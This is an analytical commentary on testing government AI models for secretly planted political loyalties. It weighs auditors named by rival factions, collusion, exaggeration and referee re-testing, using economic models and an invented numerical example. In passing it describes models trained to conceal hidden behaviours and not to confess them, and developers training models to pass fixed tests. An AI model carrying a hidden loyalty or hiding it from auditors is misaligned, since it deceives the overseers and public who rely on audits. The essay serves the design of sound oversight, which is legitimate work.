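*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a way to test models for hidden loyalties without relying on the administration. Congress would set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, either within the GAO or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress.

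The commentary argues that an administration may not have to ask for a loyal model. Developers need its contracts, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four developers worth up to $200 million each. Developers also depend on the executive branch for chip export licences and antitrust decisions. A company in that position learns to anticipate what officials would like.

An evaluator that answered to Congress would still be exposed to whichever party controlled it. The rival-faction proposal goes further by giving the opposition its own seat, which the Foundation for American Innovation does not suggest. Suppose two factions, A and B, each name a reviewer to a joint audit team. If someone has trained a model to serve A, B's nominee has a strong reason to find out, and A's nominee has the same reason to look for a loyalty to B. Neither nominee has to be impartial. The proposal leaves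 open which factions get seats, what happens when the nominees deadlock, and who would look for a loyalty that suits every faction.

### What the developer would still control

Under the proposal, rival factions would select the auditors rather than the developer. The developer might still pay them, but its money would matter less if it could not dismiss them. Each auditor would owe the seat to a faction, which could offer reappointment, a government job or standing within a political movement.

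The factions would not fully control selection if the developer could still approve individual reviewers, as OpenAI does now. Developers can normally refuse a reviewer over security or conflicts of interest, and both objections are easier to raise against a political nominee. A developer that wanted to protect a loyalty to A could reject B's most capable candidates and accept one likely to miss it. To prevent this, someone outside the company would have to vet the candidates.

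Limited access would restrict what even a determined reviewer could find. In DeAngelo's terms, B's nominee would report almost any loyalty to A that he discovered, so *r* would be close to 100%. But if the developer let him use only prompts, and prompting revealed 5% of such loyalties, audit quality would be about 5%. A hired auditor who saw the training data, found 60% of the loyalties and reported half of them would achieve 30%, six times as much.

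Naming partisans to the audit team could also reduce its access. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a partisan auditor might pass them or other confidential material to political allies. That risk would give the developer a better excuse for withholding such material than it has with METR.

The Foundation for American Innovation points to another danger, that the access a government needs to check a model also lets it influence the model. The same applies to a faction. If B's nominee could hold up a release, he might remark that the model's answers about B's leader looked suspicious, and the developer might soften them to be safe, creating the kind of bias the audit was meant to find.

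Letting the developer redact the report would damage this team's credibility more than a neutral evaluator's. If the developer removed the evidence, the public would see only an accusation against A from someone A's opponents chose. Readers might accept a conclusion without its evidence from an evaluator they trusted, but they would have little reason to accept this one.

### When opposing parties reveal the truth

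Economic theory gives some support to the idea that rivals will expose each other's secrets. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) models a decision maker who gets information from people with a stake in the decision. In the model, these people can hide facts but cannot invent them.

A knowledgeable decision maker may need only one such source. If she assumes the worst about any developer that stays silent, every developer except the worst is better off showing its evidence. But this works poorly when silence can have an innocent explanation. A developer may refuse to show its training data because it has planted a loyalty in its model or because the data are a trade secret, so she cannot assume that every refusal hides wrongdoing.

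Competition matters more when the decision maker knows too little to interpret a party's silence. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to inform her, but that it can make up for her lack of knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If every relevant fact helps some party who knows it and can prove it, all the relevant facts will be revealed. A politician who understood nothing about AI could then learn what she needed by listening to both nominees.

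Hidden loyalties meet only part of this condition. Exposing a model's loyalty to A would help B, but B's nominee would not initially know about it, and the developer holds most of the evidence needed to prove it. Even with that evidence, the nominees could disagree about whether the model's favorable statements about A came from a planted loyalty or from the mix of opinions in its training data.

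*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers cases where someone has to search for the facts. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises its argument that an employer often cannot verify evidence well enough to base pay on it, and can only reward investigators according to the decision that follows. This makes it hard to get one person to investigate both sides of a question, because conflicting pieces of evidence cancel out and lead to the same decision as no evidence at all. For instance, an auditor who has found signs of a loyalty to A gains little by searching for an innocent explanation that could undo the finding.

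Suppose it costs $1 million to investigate each side, with a 30% chance of finding decisive evidence, and the investigator earns a bonus only if the decision changes. Investigating one side gives a 30% chance of the bonus. Investigating both raises the chance only to 42%, because finding evidence on both sides leaves the decision unchanged. The extra 12 percentage points must cover the $1 million cost of the second investigation, so the bonus must be at least $8.3 million. At that minimum, the employer pays $3.5 million on average.

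The employer could instead hire two advocates and pay each only if his own side wins. Each has a 21% chance of finding evidence while the other finds none, so a bonus of about $4.8 million is enough to make each search worthwhile. The employer pays $2 million on average, which equals the cost of the two searches. If the chance of finding evidence on each side were 50% or more, no bonus of this kind would persuade a single investigator to look at both.

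This gives A's nominee a useful job even when the suspected loyalty is to A. B's nominee acts as prosecutor, and A's nominee acts as the defence by looking for innocent explanations that B's nominee would rather not find.

Beniers and colleagues argue that it can be better for advocates to take turns than to search at the same time. In most European countries, spending ministries first make the case for larger budgets, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. If both sides search at the same time and one finds evidence early, the other may give up, because the best result it can still get is a draw. Taking turns lets the employer adjust the second advocate's reward to what the first has found. But it takes longer or leaves less time for each search, which would be a problem for a developer about to release a model.

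### The cost of exaggerating

These theories assume that nobody can fake evidence. That assumption is doubtful for an AI audit, where a reviewer can choose the most damaging of a thousand conversations or describe an ambiguous answer as sinister. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) drops the assumption and models two opposed advisers who can misreport the facts but face a penalty that grows with the size of the lie.

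*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) uses a similar model to examine whether a decision maker gains from hearing a second adviser. In one example, a single biased adviser gives the same slightly favourable report whenever the truth lies between slightly bad and slightly good, much as Gujarat's auditors reported dirty plants as just inside the pollution limit. The decision maker knows that some of these reports are false but cannot tell which.

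An adviser with the opposite bias makes such lies harder to sustain, but also tells some of its own. Sanesi and Vaccari find that the decision maker gains from a second adviser if that adviser has enough to lose by misreporting. If it has little to lose, its distortions may outweigh the benefit. They also find that a sufficiently sceptical decision maker can do better with one adviser than with two. B's nominee therefore needs something to lose by exaggerating, such as the seat or a professional licence.

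Adding reviewers is not a simple cure. Sanesi and Vaccari show that full honesty is possible with three or more advisers if a lone dissenter cannot overturn what the others agree on. In a factional audit, this rule could protect a model's secret loyalty to faction A, because the developer and A's nominee may both deny the loyalty and override the one auditor who correctly reports it.

### Side deals

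Rival nominees might also prefer to collude. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed what happens when someone relies on a supervisor, such as an auditor, to report on another person's work, and the two can secretly trade favours. If a bad report would hurt the person under review more than it would benefit the supervisor, both do better to agree on a good report and share the gain.

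Suppose a developer would lose $500 million if a loyalty to A were exposed, and B's nominee would gain $10 million over his career by exposing it. Both would be better off if the developer gave him a favour worth between $10 million and $500 million to keep quiet. A hired auditor might have settled for much less, so naming a partisan makes silence more expensive, but the developer could still afford it.

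The favour is unlikely to be a cash payment, which someone might trace. Tirole mentions defence contractors that give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent. He explains that such bargains can hold without a contract because the person under review usually knows what the supervisor saw and can tell whether the supervisor reported it. A developer that had planted a loyalty would know at once if B's nominee had found it and said nothing, but B's leaders would not.

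Nominees could also make deals with each other. If one model secretly served faction A and another served faction B, A's nominee could agree to overlook the model serving B in return for B's nominee overlooking the one serving A. Political factions that bargain over laws and appointments have many ways to repay such a favour. DeAngelo's inequality would then apply to each faction, which would compare what it would gain by exposing its opponent with what it would lose by being exposed itself.

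Tirole suggests that organisations respond by keeping relationships short, bringing in independent checkers and relying on fixed rules that leave supervisors less discretion. In an AI audit, however, short terms leave little time to learn a developer's systems, and a developer can train a model to pass a fixed set of tests. Tirole also warns that independent checkers are not foolproof, because someone has to check them too.

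### A referee who re-tests the accusations

Suppose someone has planted a loyalty to A in 5% of models. An auditor paid by the developer catches 30% of these loyalties and wrongly flags 1% of the other models. B's nominee searches harder and accuses more readily, catching 90% but wrongly flagging 20%. An independent body assigns a referee to re-test every model B's nominee flags. The referee recognises 80% of real loyalties, wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms, and makes errors that are independent of the nominee's.

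In this invented example, 500 of 10,000 models are loyal to A. B's nominee flags 450 of the loyal models and 1,900 of the other 9,500. The referee confirms 360 of the 450 (80%) and 38 of the 1,900 (2%).

| Who decides | Loyal models flagged | Other models flagged | Chance that a flag is right | Chance that an unflagged model is loyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor paid by the developer | 150 | 95 | 61% | 3.6% |
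| B's nominee alone | 450 | 1,900 | 19% | 0.7% |
| B's nominee, confirmed by the referee | 360 | 38 | 90% | 1.5% |

If B's nominee worked alone, about four in five of his flags would be wrong. A government that acted on every flag would delay 1,900 sound models, and one that tired of false alarms might start to ignore accurate warnings. With the referee, the team catches 72% of loyalties, more than twice as many as the developer's auditor, and 90% of its confirmed flags are right.

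The last column shows that a favourable result is more informative when it comes from a rival's nominee. If B's nominee examines a model and finds nothing to complain about, the chance that the model is loyal to A falls from 5% to 0.7%. A favourable report from the developer's auditor lowers it only to 3.6%. The nominee's result is more reassuring because he wanted to find a problem, provided he had enough access to find one and has not made a side deal.

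A rejected flag is much less reassuring. The referee would reject 90 true flags along with 1,862 false ones, so 4.6% of those models would be loyal, almost the same share as before the audit. The team should report such a model as unconfirmed rather than cleared.

The referee could also test all 10,000 models without any nominee. It would then catch 80% of the loyalties instead of 72%, but only 68% of its flags would be right. It would also have to test more than four times as many models, and it might not do that well without the nominee's help. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, some tests worked only once the auditors knew which politician the model favoured. A nominee who knows whom to suspect can give the referee that kind of lead.

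### If the errors are not independent

The 90% figure depends on the referee's mistakes being independent of the nominee's. But the two might use the same tests and misread the same harmless behaviour. Suppose the referee's false alarms, still 2% of all sound models, all fall on models that B's nominee has also wrongly flagged. The referee would confirm 190 false accusations instead of 38, and only 65% of confirmed flags would be right.

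Overlap in what the nominee and the referee miss, by contrast, helps the team catch more loyalties, because the team confirms a loyalty only if both reviewers detect it. If their misses overlap as much as possible, the team catches 80% of loyalties instead of 72%. With overlap in both misses and false alarms, about 68% of confirmed flags are right. Correlated errors in this example therefore mainly weaken the protection against false alarms.

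The result would be worse if the nominee's reports swayed the referee. If convincing reports led the referee to confirm 30% of the false accusations, or 570 of them, only 39% of confirmed flags would be right. One precaution would be to mix flagged models with unflagged ones and ask the referee to test them all for a loyalty to A, without saying which ones B's nominee had flagged.

The answer also depends heavily on how common hidden loyalties are. If 0.5% of models have them instead of 5%, fewer than half of confirmed flags are correct, even when the errors are independent. The true share of models with hidden loyalties could be even lower, since no deliberate case is publicly known. A confirmed flag should therefore prompt a deeper investigation before anyone treats it as proof.

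English hospitals use a similar division of labour. Under Martha's Rule, which Sanesi and Vaccari discuss, patients, relatives and staff can call in a different medical team if they think nobody is acting on a patient's decline. Relatives may raise many false alarms, but they have a strong reason to notice a real problem, and the second team makes its own judgement. According to health service data, some of these reviews led to changes in treatment. Sanesi and Vaccari caution that this is not a direct test of their theory, since medical experts may have different information and need not have opposed preferences.

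Nominees' error rates could be measured before they audited anything. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. It trained the models not to confess these behaviours when asked directly. Anthropic built the set to test AI investigators, but human nominees could try it too, with some clean models mixed in. If a nominee wrongly flagged ten of 50 clean models, the referee could expect that nominee to raise a false alarm on about one clean model in five.

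Such a test would also make it easier to punish exaggeration fairly. Punishing every rejected accusation would discourage honest nominees, because most accusations would be wrong even from a sincere reviewer with the error rates in this example. It would be fairer to punish a nominee who flagged far more real models than his test results predicted. He could behave well in the test and exaggerate later, so the comparison would have to continue throughout his term. The team should also keep accusations confidential until the referee has finished, since a false headline can help a faction even if it is later corrected.

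### When competitors review each other

Elon Musk has proposed a commercial version of this idea. In July 2026 he suggested that leading developers give each other a week or two of early access to new models so that "competitors can keep each other honest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would step in only if a company was not working to fix a flagged problem. In September he suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, Curi reported.

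Competitors have the skills that political nominees might lack, and a Chinese lab would have a strong reason to look for loyalty to the American government in an American model. But it would also gain if a false alarm delayed an American product. Two weeks is a short time to search for something a developer has tried to hide, and the developer is unlikely to give a competitor its weights or training data. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but they do not share unreleased models.

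A foreign lab might also keep quiet about what it found. If it discovered a hidden trigger in an American model, its government might gain more by exploiting the trigger than by exposing it. Milgrom and Roberts's reasoning fails in that case, because the rival gains most by keeping the fact secret. Two labs that review each other's models year after year could also trade leniency, as Tirole's account of long relationships suggests.

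Some people doubt that such intense competitors would agree to mutual reviews. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks binding safety agreements between the United States and China are probably not possible now, and recommends that each country reduce the risks on its own. A lab that reviewed a foreign model without permission could examine only what the developer had made public.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire, so Goodfire's work at OpenAI may amount to a review by a competitor's ally. Anthropic could benefit if Goodfire found something embarrassing, which might encourage Goodfire to be strict. Bak-Coleman notes that readers cannot tell from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

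Goodfire only weakly resembles a faction's nominee, because Anthropic did not appoint it to this work. OpenAI selected it, controls its access and can decline to invite it back. Goodfire may have a financial tie to one developer and depend on another for its present job. These interests would bias it in opposite directions, but not necessarily equally, and an outsider cannot tell which is stronger. Under the rival-faction proposal, everyone would at least know which way each nominee was likely to lean.

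### What the proposal fixes, moves and leaves alone

If the developer could not veto nominees, the proposal would fix one important weakness of issuer-pays. The developer could no longer fill the audit team with people who hoped to be hired again, and at least one reviewer would want to find any loyalty to either faction. A chief executive allied with faction A could not keep his own name off the list of suspects if faction B's nominee helped write it.

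The auditors would depend on the factions instead of the developer. They would tend to favour the side that named them, as arbitrators and expert witnesses chosen by opposing parties do, so they would raise more false alarms about the other side and wrongly clear their own more often. This would be an improvement only if someone independent of both factions decided which accusations to believe, and that person would then depend on whoever appointed them, which would create the same conflict again.

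Letting rival factions name the audit team would not change who controls access or publication. If the developer still decided what the team could examine and removed evidence from its report, it could thwart a hostile nominee almost as easily as a friendly auditor. The developer would also still pay for the audit unless a levy or public fund replaced its fee, but this would be the least urgent thing to change once the developer could no longer choose or dismiss the team.

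A more modest version would let each faction name suspects instead of reviewers. An independently assigned auditor with full access would have to test for loyalty to every person or group on the combined list and tell each faction how it had done so. The factions would never handle the developer's secrets and could not delay a release. They would also have no reviewer present to notice a careless test, so this version would catch less than a team of rivals if the assigned auditor was weak. But it would keep much of the benefit of the factions' mutual suspicion, and a developer would find it harder to justify refusing access.
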